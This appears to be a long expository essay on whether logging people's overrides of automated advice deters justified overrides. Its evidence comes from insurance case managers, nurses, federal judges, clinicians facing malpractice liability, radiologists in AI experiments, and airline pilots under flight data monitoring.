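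For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. Nobody can keep each patient's stay within that margin, so the target makes sense only as an average over many patients. An employee could then allow one patient three extra days if others left early. But every extension, justified or not, would use up part of a small allowance. In the threshold model, this strengthens the deterrent to every override, and that kind of pressure can suppress overrides of even obvious errors.

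UnitedHealth rejects this account. It says that the prediction is a guide for planning a patient's care and that physicians make the decisions to refuse coverage, using Medicare's criteria. Both accounts could be partly true, because a physician might sign every refusal according to the rules while the employees who prepare the cases are under pressure to propose an end date close to the predicted one.

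In the same month, the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota. Their complaint alleges that more than 90% of the refusals that patients appealed were later reversed. Reviewers of appeals look at the medical records, so a reversal is some evidence that a longer stay was justified at the time. But the plaintiffs also say that only a tiny fraction of patients appeal, and those who do probably have stronger cases than the rest. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith to continue, without deciding whether the allegations were true. The plaintiffs are suing over lost care, so even a verdict in their favour might not establish what happened to employees who departed from the prediction.

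The documents and interviews are good evidence that employees felt pressure to follow the software, but much weaker evidence of how much their behaviour changed. Measuring the change would require comparing how often employees supported longer stays before and after the margin fell from 3% to 1%, and reviewing the patients' records to see which of those stays were necessary.

### What nurses report

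In a survey covered by a trade magazine, 65% of hospital nursing professionals reported behavioural tracking (Diaz, 2026, *AI is making hospital nursing professionals feel watched*). A hospital that tracks where its nurses go and how long they take doesn't necessarily record when they reject the software's advice. But the threshold model depends on what people expect, and a nurse who already feels watched may assume that someone will also see an override.

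Wells and Park (2026) drew on focus groups for *AI Comes for Nursing*, a report published by the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry. They write that hospitals often expect nurses to work with untested tools without telling them who is responsible when a tool makes an error. A nurse who doesn't know who will answer for a wrong alert might follow it to avoid standing out, or might check everything twice. The report opens with an invented nurse, based on real accounts, who spends a week failing to find anyone with the authority to override the scheduling software. She is stopped by having no way to override it, rather than by fear.

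All this evidence is testimony, which shows what nurses believe about the tools and their employers. Fear of punishment is real enough to have prompted a bill in California against retaliation. But testimony can't establish how many alerts nurses followed against their better judgement, or whether they would have been right to reject them.

### Judges who had to report their departures

Federal sentencing in the United States is a comparable case that involved no software. Guidelines gave judges a range of sentences for each case, based on the offence and the defendant's criminal history. A judge could depart from the range for certain reasons, much as a caseworker can override a score. Many members of Congress thought judges were going below the range too often, and in April 2003 Congress passed the Feeney Amendment as part of a law on crimes against children.

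The amendment required judges to give specific written reasons for a departure. Courts had to send the documents from each sentencing to the US Sentencing Commission, which had to let congressional committees see them. In July 2003 the Attorney General told federal prosecutors to report to the Justice Department departures they had opposed. Chief Justice William Rehnquist warned that collecting information on individual judges could look like an attempt to intimidate them.

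The rest of the amendment changed the law. Appeal courts had mostly deferred to the trial judge on whether a departure was justified, but now they had to consider the question afresh. Congress also cut the permitted grounds for leniency in sexual offences and crimes against children, and told the Commission to make departures substantially rarer in general.

Beth Freeborn and Monica Hartmann (2010), in *Judicial Discretion and Sentencing Behavior*, found that judges departed downwards less often after the amendment. This is consistent with the deterrence argument, but a much simpler explanation is that judges obeyed a stricter law. A judge who expects the appeal court to overturn a lenient sentence has a reason to avoid it even if no committee in Congress will see the file. Because the new reporting rules and legal limits were introduced together, comparing sentences before and after April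 2003 can't show how much each contributed.

In January 2005, in *United States v. Booker*, the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory and struck down the stricter review on appeal. Courts still had to send their reasons and documents to the Commission, but sentences below the guideline range became much more common. Reporting was evidently not enough to hold departures down once the law allowed them, which suggests that the legal limits had been the main restraint in 2003. The inference is loose, because the decision gave judges more freedom than they had before the amendment, and such a large change could easily hide a modest effect of reporting.

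Federal judges are also about as hard to intimidate as any public official, because they hold office for life and Congress can't cut their pay. A Polish job counsellor or an insurance case manager who sees a warning that the system registers every change has far more to lose, so a weak effect on judges wouldn't prove a weak effect on them. We also can't tell from the sentencing figures whether the departures that judges gave up were justified, since nobody has a list of correct sentences for comparison.

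## Legal liability of clinicians who follow or reject automated advice

Doctors can be sued over a treatment, unlike federal judges, who can't be sued over a sentence. A doctor who overrides an alert may therefore expect the record of that override to come up in court years later, before people who know the patient was harmed. Whether that gives the doctor a reason to follow the software depends on what legally counts as a mistake and on how jurors view the doctor's decision.

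### Negligence and the four cases

A patient who sues for malpractice usually has to prove negligence, which means showing that the doctor owed a duty of care, that the treatment fell below the standard of care, and that this caused the injury. The standard of care is roughly what a competent doctor in the same speciality would have done in similar circumstances, and expert witnesses tell the court what that is. Where the profession is divided, a doctor can usually rely on the practice of a respectable minority.

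The legal test for negligence is close to the definition of a justified override, because a bad outcome alone does not make a doctor negligent. But negligence law compares the doctor with other doctors, so a doctor with good evidence that an unusual treatment suits a particular patient may be right to override advice to give the usual one and still find the decision hard to defend.

Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, applied these rules to AI. In one of their examples, a hospital uses an AI system to advise on the chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. The advice may be right or wrong for her, and her doctor may follow or reject it. The table shows how American malpractice law would usually treat the four cases.

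| | The advice was right | The advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor followed it | Usually no injury, so no claim | Exposed if the advice departed from standard care, usually protected if it matched standard care |
| Doctor rejected it | Exposed if the advice matched standard care, usually protected if it departed from standard care | Usually no injury, so no claim |

On this analysis, liability depends on the treatment and very little on whether the doctor agreed with the software. A doctor who gives the standard dose is fairly safe even if the AI correctly recommended something else, while one who harms a patient with an unusual dose is exposed to liability even if the AI recommended it. Price and colleagues worried that the law would therefore discourage doctors from following good but unusual advice. Gerke was still telling Medical Economics (2025) that the safest way to use AI for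 now is as a "confirmatory tool".

The third premise of the deterrence argument is that a person faces worse consequences for wrongly overriding the system than for wrongly following it. This is therefore true only when the software recommends standard care, and the reverse is true when it recommends something unusual.

The standard itself may change. In 2024 the American Law Institute, a private body whose summaries of the law influence many courts, moved away from relying strictly on what doctors customarily do. *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025) describes the revised standard as reasonable care, under which a jury can sometimes find that the customary treatment was not good enough. A patient could then argue that a competent doctor would have followed the AI's unusual but correct advice. That would remove some of the protection shown in the table's lower left cell, although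 according to the same article many courts will probably keep relying on prevailing practice for now.

### How potential jurors judge the doctor

Jurors may not reason the way legal scholars expect. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports a March 2020 experiment that tested this on about 2,000 American adults, of whom 1,356 passed the comprehension checks and met the other conditions for inclusion. Each person read one version of the ovarian cancer story, in which the AI recommended either the standard dose of 900 milligrams every three weeks or an unusual dose of 4,500 milligrams, and the doctor either accepted the advice or gave the other dose. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

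Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 with 1,202 American and 1,358 German adults. They also recruited 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on judge-appointed medical experts, whereas American courts use juries. Higher ratings in the table mean participants thought the decision was more reasonable.

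| What the doctor did | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted advice to give the standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Rejected it and gave the unusual dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Accepted advice to give the unusual dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | about 6.1 |
| Rejected it and gave the standard dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

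Comparing doctors who gave the same dose isolates the effect of overriding. In 2020, potential jurors gave a doctor who chose the standard dose a score of 5.77 when the AI had supported it and 4.55 when the AI had advised against it. For the unusual dose, the scores were 5.09 and 3.87. Going against the AI therefore lowered the score by 1.22 points for either dose, while giving the unusual dose instead of the standard one lowered it by only 0.68. These potential jurors cared more about whether the doctor had agreed with the software than about whether the treatment was standard, contrary to what the legal analysis would predict.

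This is the most direct support so far for the third premise. Among Americans in 2023, however, the penalty for going against the software was 0.42 points, about a third of its earlier size. The German physicians penalised a doctor who gave the unusual dose against advice by about 0.8 points. They penalised a doctor who gave the standard dose against advice by only 0.24 points, an effect too small for their sample to confirm. Among German adults, the corresponding penalties were 0.07 and 0.30. The question's wording changed slightly between the two studies, so the American figures don't prove that attitudes softened.

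The results also differ from those for the judge who gave a repeat drunk driver probation. Readers did not blame that judge significantly more for rejecting an algorithm's advice. People may think software has more authority over a drug dose than over a criminal sentence. A penalty for overriding in one profession may not apply in another.

Neither dosing experiment shows how jurors would treat a justified override. The researchers varied the advice and the decision, but not the doctor's reasons for disagreeing. A real jury would hear those reasons, along with experts from both sides. Most malpractice claims settle before reaching a jury, but lawyers settle with a likely verdict in mind, so jurors' attitudes can still affect what a claim is worth.

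Even if jurors dislike overrides, a doctor who is sure that the advice is wrong may be legally safer rejecting it. Tobia and colleagues point out that the risk of liability depends on how likely the patient is to be harmed and how likely a court is to blame the doctor for that harm. Suppose that following the advice carries a 20% chance of harm and a 30% chance of liability if harm occurs, so the overall risk of liability is 6%. If overriding cuts the chance of harm to 5% but doubles the chance of liability for that harm to 60%, the overall risk is 3%. The penalty for overriding therefore matters most when the two treatments look about equally dangerous, which is also where the threshold model predicts the most deterrence.

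### Radiologists who disagree with a flag

Overrides are easier to identify in radiology than in dosing, because the software often simply labels a scan normal or abnormal. Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, led an experiment in which more than 1,300 people considered malpractice cases. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), participants considered radiologists more culpable for missing an abnormality if the AI had detected it. Bernstein warned that a radiologist in that position could be worse off than one who missed the same abnormality without using AI.

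In one of the cases, a radiologist overlooked bleeding in a patient's brain, and the patient suffered irreversible damage. Mock jurors were less likely to find the radiologist liable if the AI had also interpreted the scan as normal, or if they knew the AI's error rates. A juror who learns that a system raises many false alarms has reason to think a careful radiologist might dismiss one.

A follow-up experiment used the same brain scan and changed only how the radiologist worked. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who wrongly rejected the AI's abnormal flag. When the radiologist looked at the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, nearly 75% of jurors said the radiologist had failed in the duty of care. When the radiologist read the scan both before and after seeing the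 AI's result, 53% said so.

The radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion in both versions, so jurors evidently gave credit for how the decision was made. This is encouraging for anyone designing a record, because a hospital that stores the radiologist's first opinion before displaying the AI's can later show that the radiologist examined the scan independently. Still, more than half the jurors sided against the radiologist who had looked twice. The study did not examine whether the bleed was visible enough that a competent radiologist should have seen it, so its results don't show whether jurors were condemning a justified override or a careless one.

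Radiologists also face more legal risk when they overrule an "abnormal" result than when they overrule a "normal" one. If a radiologist wrongly overrules a "normal" result, the patient has an unnecessary scan, which few people sue over. If a radiologist wrongly overrules an "abnormal" result, they may miss a cancer or a bleed. Fear of a lawsuit should therefore make radiologists accept more of the AI's "abnormal" results, but not more of its "normal" ones. Grayson Baird, who worked on both experiments, told Penn State that radiologists already have too much reason not to disagree with AI, and that patients suffer anxiety and unnecessary tests as a result.

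### How an override reaches a court

In an American lawsuit, a patient harmed by a drug can demand relevant documents from the other side before trial. These can include the audit trail, an automatic list of who opened the patient's record, what they did and when. Ridgely and Greenberg (2012), in *Too Many Alerts, Too Much Liability*, note that electronic audit trails generally capture more than paper ones did. An electronic record can show that a doctor saw a warning about prescribing two drugs together and dismissed it, while a paper chart might show only that the doctor prescribed them.

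In *The hidden dangers of EHR pop-up fatigue*, published by the American Medical Association, the physician and software adviser Sheryl Bushman explains that electronic health record systems store what a user clicks, what the user doesn't click, and sometimes how long a page stays open. If a doctor dismissed a warning two seconds after it appeared, a lawyer can argue that nobody could have read it in that time, and the doctor might reply that it was the fortieth identical warning that day.

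Some imaging departments leave an even plainer record. *Radiologist burnout* describes departments that keep the AI's findings permanently on the stored images. Anyone who later opens a scan can compare the software's mark with the radiologist's report and see any disagreement, even without a separate override log.

Time stamps can also protect the clinician. In one survey of radiologists, several complained that the AI's result sometimes appeared only after they had signed their report, and one feared that it could "frame" them. If the system stores both times, the radiologist can prove that there was no warning to override when they signed. Lawyers and safety experts also commonly advise doctors to protect themselves by writing down why a recommendation doesn't suit a particular patient. The nonsense that physicians in Riyadh typed into the reason box would not protect them, even though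 most of the overrides that pharmacists checked were appropriate.

Greenberg and Ridgely (2011) argue in *Clinical Decision Support and Malpractice Risk* that excessive warnings may make doctors' legal position worse. When software warns too often, doctors learn to dismiss warnings without reading them. Sooner or later a doctor dismisses an important one, and the hospital then has proof that the doctor received it. Software companies could remove the useless warnings, but they may hesitate because a patient could sue over one they deleted.

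Companies may overestimate the legal risk of showing fewer warnings. Under ordinary principles of product liability, a company can probably offer a shorter, better-chosen list without a high risk of litigation, especially if regulators or professional bodies publish lists of the interactions that matter most. The abundance of warnings also gives the doctor an argument. If competent doctors override nearly every alert of a certain type, overriding it is customary practice, and the doctor can use the hospital's own figures to prove it. Data on how often the alert is wrong could also support the defence, just as error rates helped the radiologist with mock jurors.

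No one knows how often a clinician's decision to follow or reject automated advice has determined the outcome of a court case. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, searched 803 court cases and analysed 51 decisions about physical injuries involving AI or other software, some from outside medicine. The cases fell into three main groups: defective software for managing care, software that clinicians consulted in making decisions, and faulty software inside medical devices. Cases about clinicians overriding correct advice did not form a separate group.

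The best-known case in the second group, *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems*, concerns the opposite mistake. A young adult whose relatives had congenital heart defects went for heart screening, and the software wrongly reported a normal result. The physicians accepted it, and the patient died weeks later. The court let the claim go to trial on the allegation that the physicians should have scrutinised the result or reached the right answer themselves. This gives doctors who read about the case a reason to override more. A proposal in California would limit this kind of blame for failing to override.

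Published court decisions are a poor guide to what happens in most disputes. If a hospital's lawyers see an embarrassing override in the audit trail, they may settle quickly, and the case will never appear in a search like Mello and Guha's. The few published decisions therefore can't show that override logs are harmless to doctors, but they also give doctors little reason to think that courts treat overriding a system more harshly than following it.

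### The conviction of RaDonda Vaught

Many clinicians know of one criminal trial that involved an override. In December 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, Tennessee, went to get Versed, a sedative that a doctor had prescribed for a patient. Fortune (2022) describes what followed as a cascade of mistakes. Vaught couldn't find the drug in the electronic medication cabinet, so she used the cabinet's override, which lets nurses take out drugs not yet approved for the patient. She took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing, and the patient died.

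On 25 March 2022, a jury convicted Vaught of criminally negligent homicide and abuse of an impaired adult. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses make exit plans after RaDonda Vaught's conviction* calls the case a rare example of criminal charges for a medical error. She faced up to eight years in prison but received three years' probation.

A cabinet's record can prove that a nurse used the override, when, and which drug the nurse took, but not what the nurse thought the drug was or whether colleagues on the same ward used the override every day. In Vaught's case, the record probably added little to what the hospital already knew, because she reported the error promptly. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *What's changed 1 year after RaDonda Vaught's conviction?*, she accepted responsibility but maintained that working conditions and other factors had contributed.

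Vaught's override was not justified. She took vecuronium by mistake, although its name was on the vial in her hand. She had not judged that the patient needed it and that the cabinet was wrong to withhold it. One could defend overriding the cabinet to get an urgent sedative, but not to get a paralysing drug that nobody had prescribed. Even after the override, checking the label would have prevented the death. A nurse therefore can't infer from this case what would happen after a careful override that turned out badly.

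It may still deter such overrides. A nurse who remembers only that someone overrode a cabinet and ended up in court could wait for a pharmacist's approval while a patient needs a drug urgently. The reactions that journalists and researchers collected are mostly about fear, resignation and the reporting of errors:

- Emma Moore, a nurse practitioner in Portland, Oregon, wondered whether she could be next and quit days after the verdict, as KFF Health News' *Why Nurses Are Raging and Quitting After the RaDonda Vaught Verdict* recounts.
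- Gabe Wardi, a critical care specialist in San Diego, told Fortune that a "sizeable percentage" of nurses had changed how they practised.
- The American Association of Critical-Care Nurses predicted that the verdict would harm timely and honest reporting of errors (AACN (2022) issued its statement four days after the conviction).

Only Wardi's remark is about changes in practice already under way, and it is one doctor's impression. Measuring an effect on overrides would require comparing how often nurses used them before and after March 2022, and checking patients' charts for cases where nurses needed to override but didn't. The comparison would have to account for the pandemic, which changed the patients and the staffing at the same time.

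Paradiso (2022), in *Rebuilding trust in just culture*, writes that nurses already feared taking individual blame for failures of the system before the verdict. "Just culture" is the idea that people should be able to report honest mistakes without fear of punishment. Vaught's experience gave nurses reason to doubt that they could. *This is an absolute witch-hunt for nursing, and nobody feels safe*, a qualitative study of nurses after the case, notes that she reported the error as her employer required and lost her job eight days later.

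A prosecution may discourage nurses from reporting errors without making them override less. The medication cabinet still logs every withdrawal, but an error report depends on someone choosing to write it. The hospital can then have just as many overrides but fewer explanations of them.

### What clinicians fear and what they do

Some clinicians say they worry about the legal consequences of disagreeing with AI. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) surveyed 65 radiologists who read head scans remotely with an AI tool that flags bleeding in the brain. Twenty-one (32.3%) agreed that they felt legally vulnerable if they overrode it. Physicians interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, a study about psychiatry, were also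 wary of the legal risk when their assessment differed from the AI's. Some of them also expected to be blamed if they trusted the AI and a patient died by suicide.

A radiologist who feels vulnerable could still override the AI. Of the 65 radiologists in Del Gaizo's survey, only two said they trusted the AI when it conflicted with their own first impression, and only four said they looked less carefully at a scan after the AI had marked it normal. Twenty agreed that frequent false alarms made them second-guess their decisions. The survey did not record whether radiologists who distrusted the AI and felt vulnerable overrode it or ordered an extra scan to be safe.

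Prescribers' behavior suggests that a general fear of lawsuits doesn't prevent most overrides. The Riyadh physicians overrode about 95% of their alerts even though the system stored every one, and the AMA cites a nearly identical figure for drug interaction alerts in a large teaching hospital system. Doctors may have obeyed some of the remaining alerts against their better judgement, so these rates can't rule out deterrence. They do show that doctors who receive many mostly useless warnings will override most of them even though a lawyer might later read the log.

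The closest thing to a direct test is an earlier experiment by Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), reported in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays on four occasions, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half the patients had lung cancer. The radiologists worked without AI the first time, then received results from what they believed were three different AI programs on the other occasions. The researchers had written these results themselves and made 12 of them wrong, flagging eight healthy patients as abnormal and labelling four patients with cancer as normal.

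The radiologists were told before one session that the AI's results would be saved in the patient's file, and before another that they would be deleted. Saving the results would also preserve a record of any disagreement with them. In a further session, the results were saved and the program also drew a box around the suspicious area. The analysis excluded one radiologist, who had partly guessed the study's purpose and hadn't noticed the instructions about saving.

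| | Healthy patients wrongly flagged: follow-up recommended | Patients with cancer labelled normal: no follow-up recommended |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 51.4% | 2.7% |
| AI result deleted | 80.5% | 26.7% |
| AI result saved | 86.0% | 33.0% |
| AI result saved, with box | 80.5% | 20.7% |

The radiologists agreed with more of the AI's wrong results when they thought those results would be kept in the file. The difference was statistically significant for false alarms (p = 0.03) but not for missed cancers (p = 0.13). Bernstein and colleagues interpret this as a preference for the legally safer option of agreeing with an AI whose result is on record.

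Saving the AI's result had a small effect compared with the AI itself. When the result would not be kept, a wrong flag raised needless follow-up by 29 percentage points over reading alone. Saving the result added another 5.5 points, which is only about two decisions, since five radiologists each read eight falsely flagged patients per session, for a total of 40 readings. Drawing a box brought needless follow-up back down to 80.5% even though the result was saved, but the experiment had no session with a box and a deleted result for comparison.

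The researchers knew from biopsies and CT scans which patients had cancer, so they could identify the wrong advice, but they could not tell which overrides the X-ray alone would have justified. Without AI, the radiologists wanted a follow-up scan for about half of the eight healthy patients, so those images must have been ambiguous, and accepting a flag on one of them may have been reasonable.

The radiologists also faced no risk of harming a real patient or being sued. Bernstein and colleagues regard this as the experiment's most important limitation, because they could not reproduce the consequences a saved AI result might have for a radiologist in practice. The effect could be larger when the threat is real, or smaller if radiologists who see saved AI results every day stop thinking about them.

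## Pilots and controllers whose actions are recorded

Bernstein's radiologists read some of their X-rays believing that the AI's result would be deleted. Airline pilots rarely have that privacy, because recorders on a modern airliner store what the pilots and the autopilot do throughout the flight, and most airlines examine the data even when nothing has gone wrong. One airline may use the data to improve training and another to issue warning letters, so aviation is a good place to study whether people respond to being recorded or to what others do with the record.

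### What the airline sees

Flight data monitoring is the routine analysis of data from ordinary flights. In the United States it is usually called flight operational quality assurance (FOQA). According to AVweb's *FOQA*, the data come from quick access recorders, which airlines can download without waiting for an accident. The recorders store the aircraft's speed, height and engine power, and whether the autopilot is on.

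Software compares each flight with preset limits and flags any breach, which pilots call an exceedance. It might flag a descent faster than 1,000 feet a minute near the ground, or an approach to the runway more than 20 knots too fast. Airlines choose how much to flag. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), a study for the non-profit Flight Safety Foundation, found that many monitoring programmes report an approach only if it breaks more than one limit, although most airlines tell crews to abandon the landing if it breaks even one.

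In a typical American programme, analysts review flagged flights using data that don't identify the crew. Only a "gatekeeper", usually from the pilots' union, can find out who was flying and contact them. At an airline without this arrangement, a manager can telephone the pilots directly.

### Who may use the data, and for what

Most American protection for these data limits how the government can use them. Under a rule in the FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001), now 14 CFR 13.401, the FAA will not use data from an approved programme in enforcement action against an airline or its employees, "except for criminal or deliberate acts". American airlines don't have to run a programme or get it approved, but the FAA's guidance to airlines, *Flight Operational Quality Assurance*, makes approval a condition of the protection.

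The rule does not stop an airline from disciplining its own pilots. A union agreement may protect them, but some pilots may have no such protection. Publicity is another worry. The U.S. Code limits what the FAA may disclose to the public from these programmes, but that limit does not determine whether an injured passenger's lawyer can obtain the data from the airline. AVweb lists civil lawsuits among the fears that have held such programmes back.

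The exception for deliberate acts matters for overrides because people usually override on purpose. A pilot who drifts 300 feet too high through inattention is clearly protected, but one who knowingly breaks a procedure because the automation seems wrong may not be.

Other protections cover reports that people choose to write. American pilots and controllers can describe a mistake to NASA, which passes on the lessons without the names. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* rule bars the regulator from using these reports for enforcement unless they concern an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of an inadvertent violation from another source, it will also generally waive the penalty for a pilot who reported it to NASA within ten days.

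European law goes further, because it also restrains employers. Regulation 376/2014 requires pilots, controllers and other aviation staff to report certain kinds of event within 72 hours. Its definition of "just culture" rules out punishment for acts or decisions that fit a person's experience and training, but not for gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. An employer may not penalise an employee for what they report unless the employee committed wilful misconduct or showed a serious disregard for an obvious risk. National criminal law still applies. Separate European rules require airlines to monitor flight data on large aeroplanes, and the monitoring must be non-punitive.

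The European standard is close to the definition of a justified override because it judges a decision by what a person with the same training could reasonably have done. But it can only help if pilots believe their airline will apply it.

### Flying by hand while the airline watches

Many pilots say they don't trust their airline with the data. The largest source on why pilots leave the autopilot on is the *Aircraft Handling and Manual Flying Skills Report* (2020) from IATA, the airlines' trade association. IATA sent a questionnaire to more than 8,000 people in aviation and received answers from 5,650 pilots. The sample was not random. About 30% of those who gave their region were based in Europe, 26% in the Middle East and North Africa, and only 4% in North America.

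When IATA asked pilots whether they had ever been reluctant to disengage the autopilot, 1,269 of the 3,452 who answered (37%) said yes. Their comments mention fatigue, bad weather, busy airspace, lack of practice, company policy, a punitive culture and the fear of an exceedance. IATA did not count how many pilots gave each reason, so the survey does not show how many were reluctant because of monitoring.

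One pilot commented that the data are "used to punish pilots" and that colleagues keep the autopilot on from shortly after take-off until just before landing. Another wrote of a computer "breathing on your neck". A third said the airline would punish any safety incident during manual flying if the pilot could have used the automation instead. This is an example of the deterrence argument's third premise, because a pilot is punished more for the same mistake after taking over from the autopilot.

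IATA counted the situations in which pilots said they would avoid flying by hand. In 4,264 written answers, it found 1,620 mentions of bad weather, 1,417 of poor visibility, 700 of traffic and 567 of fatigue. It sorted the answers using an accident classification scheme's categories, none of which covered monitoring or punishment. The survey also asked pilots to rank eight possible causes of fading manual skills, which did not include monitoring. The most common first choice, made by 1,129 pilots, was airline policies that favour automation.

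A better clue comes from a question about what pilots would do if they lost track of the aircraft's situation while the autopilot was on. Most (79%) said they would leave it on. Of the 2,718 who gave reasons, 96% wanted to reduce their workload, 6% lacked confidence in their own flying, and 9% wrote in another reason, mainly "company policy and consequences". More might have chosen that reason if it had been a listed option. Leaving the autopilot on may also be the right decision, because, as one pilot pointed out, two confused people flying by hand can make matters worse.

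The differences between regions fit the idea that how recordings are used affects pilots' willingness to fly manually. European pilots work under rules that forbid punitive monitoring. When IATA asked about their recent manual flying, more of them ticked approaches (943) than "take-off and landing only" (877). In the Middle East and North Africa, 406 ticked approaches and 938 "take-off and landing only". But 57% of the European pilots said their airline allowed manual flying without limits, compared with 13% in the Middle East and North Africa. A pilot whose airline forbids manual flying will leave the autopilot on whether or not anyone studies the data. To separate the two influences, IATA would have had to compare pilots who had the same permission to fly manually but different expectations of punishment.

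Training may matter as well. Massy-Beresford and Broderick report in *ICAO Study* that a working group of the United Nations aviation agency attributed pilots' dependence on automation to insufficient training and guidance.

Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) describes a later questionnaire to heads of training and chief pilots at 22 or 23 airlines (the article gives both figures). One comment was that fear of showing up in the data is "quite high" and limits how much pilots fly by hand. This is a manager's impression of what pilots feel, and again there is no figure for the share of pilots who fly less by hand for this reason. The organisers planned an anonymous survey for 2026, which could measure that share if it asks pilots to choose among reasons.

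Most of the hand flying described in the two surveys is practice, done in good weather with a working autopilot, so a pilot who skips it has not missed a justified override. Neither survey shows that pilots left an autopilot engaged when it was making a mistake. The harm from skipping practice comes later, if the automation fails and the pilot no longer has the skill to take over. In the threshold model, overriding a wrong system fixes the problem, so the model leaves out pilots who are right to override but may be too out of practice to fly the aircraft safely.

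Flight data can also reveal this loss of skill. At one airline outside Europe, analysts found that 25–30% of pilots made heavy use of the rudder after disconnecting the autopilot on approach, though the landings were not necessarily flagged as bad. An airline that reassured its pilots by ending data collection would not have known what to retrain. IATA recommends that airlines keep monitoring manual flying without punishing pilots.

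### Landings that pilots should have abandoned

In a go-around, the crew abandons a landing, climbs away and tries again. This resembles an override because the pilots break off a course of action already under way, although that course may be their own plan and not the autopilot's. Airlines require a go-around when an approach is "unstable" below a certain height, for example because the aircraft is too fast, off the correct path or not yet set up to land.

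Crews hardly ever comply with the rule to abandon an unstable approach. Studies cited by Blajev and Curtis found that 3.5–4% of approaches are unstable and that crews continue 95–97% of those to a landing. Out of 1,000 approaches, then, 35 to 40 are unstable and crews abandon one or two. The Flight Safety Foundation estimates that a go-around would have prevented 83% of the accidents in which an aircraft ran off the runway.

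The project surveyed 2,340 pilots to test an obvious explanation, fear of punishment. Pilots who had experienced both a go-around and an unstable landing in the previous five years were randomly assigned to recall either their latest go-around or their latest unstable landing. The table compares the two groups.

| | Recalled a go-around | Recalled landing from an unstable approach |
|---|---|---|
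| Saw the instability as risky or unmanageable (1 to 6) | 4.20 | 2.36 |
| Expected the company to support a go-around (1 to 6) | 5.06 | 4.95 |
| Said the company reprimands go-arounds | 7% | 4% |
| Said the company reprimands unstable approaches | 50% | 45% |
| Felt pressure from peers or the profession to land (1 to 4) | 1.55 | 1.81 |
| Thought afterwards that the decision was right (1 to 6) | 5.74 | 3.51 |

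Hardly any pilots expected a reprimand for going around, and about half said their company reprimanded pilots for landing instead. If blame were the main influence, go-arounds would be common, but they aren't. Most pilots who landed didn't think the approach was dangerous. In the threshold model, p was too low for them to consider overriding, so the size of the penalty hardly mattered.

The researchers randomised which event each pilot recalled, but the go-arounds had happened in worse conditions, with more wind shear and more wet or icy runways. Pilots may have perceived more risk in those events because the conditions were more dangerous. The events had also happened about three years earlier on average, so regret could have affected how pilots remembered them.

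Colleagues seem to have influenced pilots more than management did, so a captain may care more about what the first officer thinks than about what a data analyst might later think. Pilots who landed reported slightly more peer pressure than those who went around, while both groups said company pressure had a negligible influence. Across the whole survey, 56% of pilots who recalled a go-around remembered someone prompting the crew to go around, compared with 13% of those who recalled landing.

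The threat of a reprimand for landing was also weaker than it sounds. Blajev and Curtis surveyed 128 airline managers, and 37% disagreed with the statement that they debriefed every crew that broke the go-around policy. Only 54 estimated their own company's compliance with the policy, and their average was 34%, about ten times the industry's figure. Most of these managers could have looked up the answer, because 91% of the companies surveyed had a flight data programme, but such records are unlikely to change much if nobody reads them.

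Blajev and Curtis recommend that airlines set targets for compliance and follow up every unstable landing without punishing the crew. Their surveys did not test whether this works, or whether requiring a report after each go-around changes the number of go-arounds. The answers suggest that a promise not to punish go-arounds achieves little by itself, since nearly all the pilots already worked for companies that didn't punish go-arounds. A couple of airlines told the researchers that their compliance was close to 100%, but the report doesn't explain how they achieved this.

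Landing from an unstable approach is not always a mistake. Crews reported that one go-around in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding one of the aircraft's limits. Blajev and Curtis think the usual criteria for an unstable approach include some approaches with very little risk, and many pilots consider the criteria unrealistic. A pilot approaching a long, dry runway slightly too fast may be right to land. The 3% figure therefore measures how often pilots follow the policy, and nobody has counted how many of the go-arounds they skipped would have been justified.

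### Explaining a departure after an emergency

Under 14 CFR 91.3, the captain has final authority over the aircraft and may depart from the flight rules as far as an emergency requires. The captain then has to send the FAA a written report only if the FAA asks for one. This emergency exception protects some of the deliberate acts that the rule on flight data does not protect.

A second rule, 14 CFR 91.123, lets a pilot depart from a controller's clearance or instruction in an emergency or when the collision-avoidance system orders a climb or descent. The pilot must tell air traffic control as soon as possible. If controllers gave the aircraft priority in an emergency, they can also request a detailed report, due within 48 hours.

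In the collision case, a pilot who follows the automated warning overrides the controller. The American rule requires pilots to give notice if they obey the warning and leave their clearance, but not if they ignore it and stay on the cleared path. If this duty deterred anyone, it would push pilots towards ignoring the warning, which is more dangerous. European rules avoid this imbalance by making the warning itself reportable, whatever the crew did.

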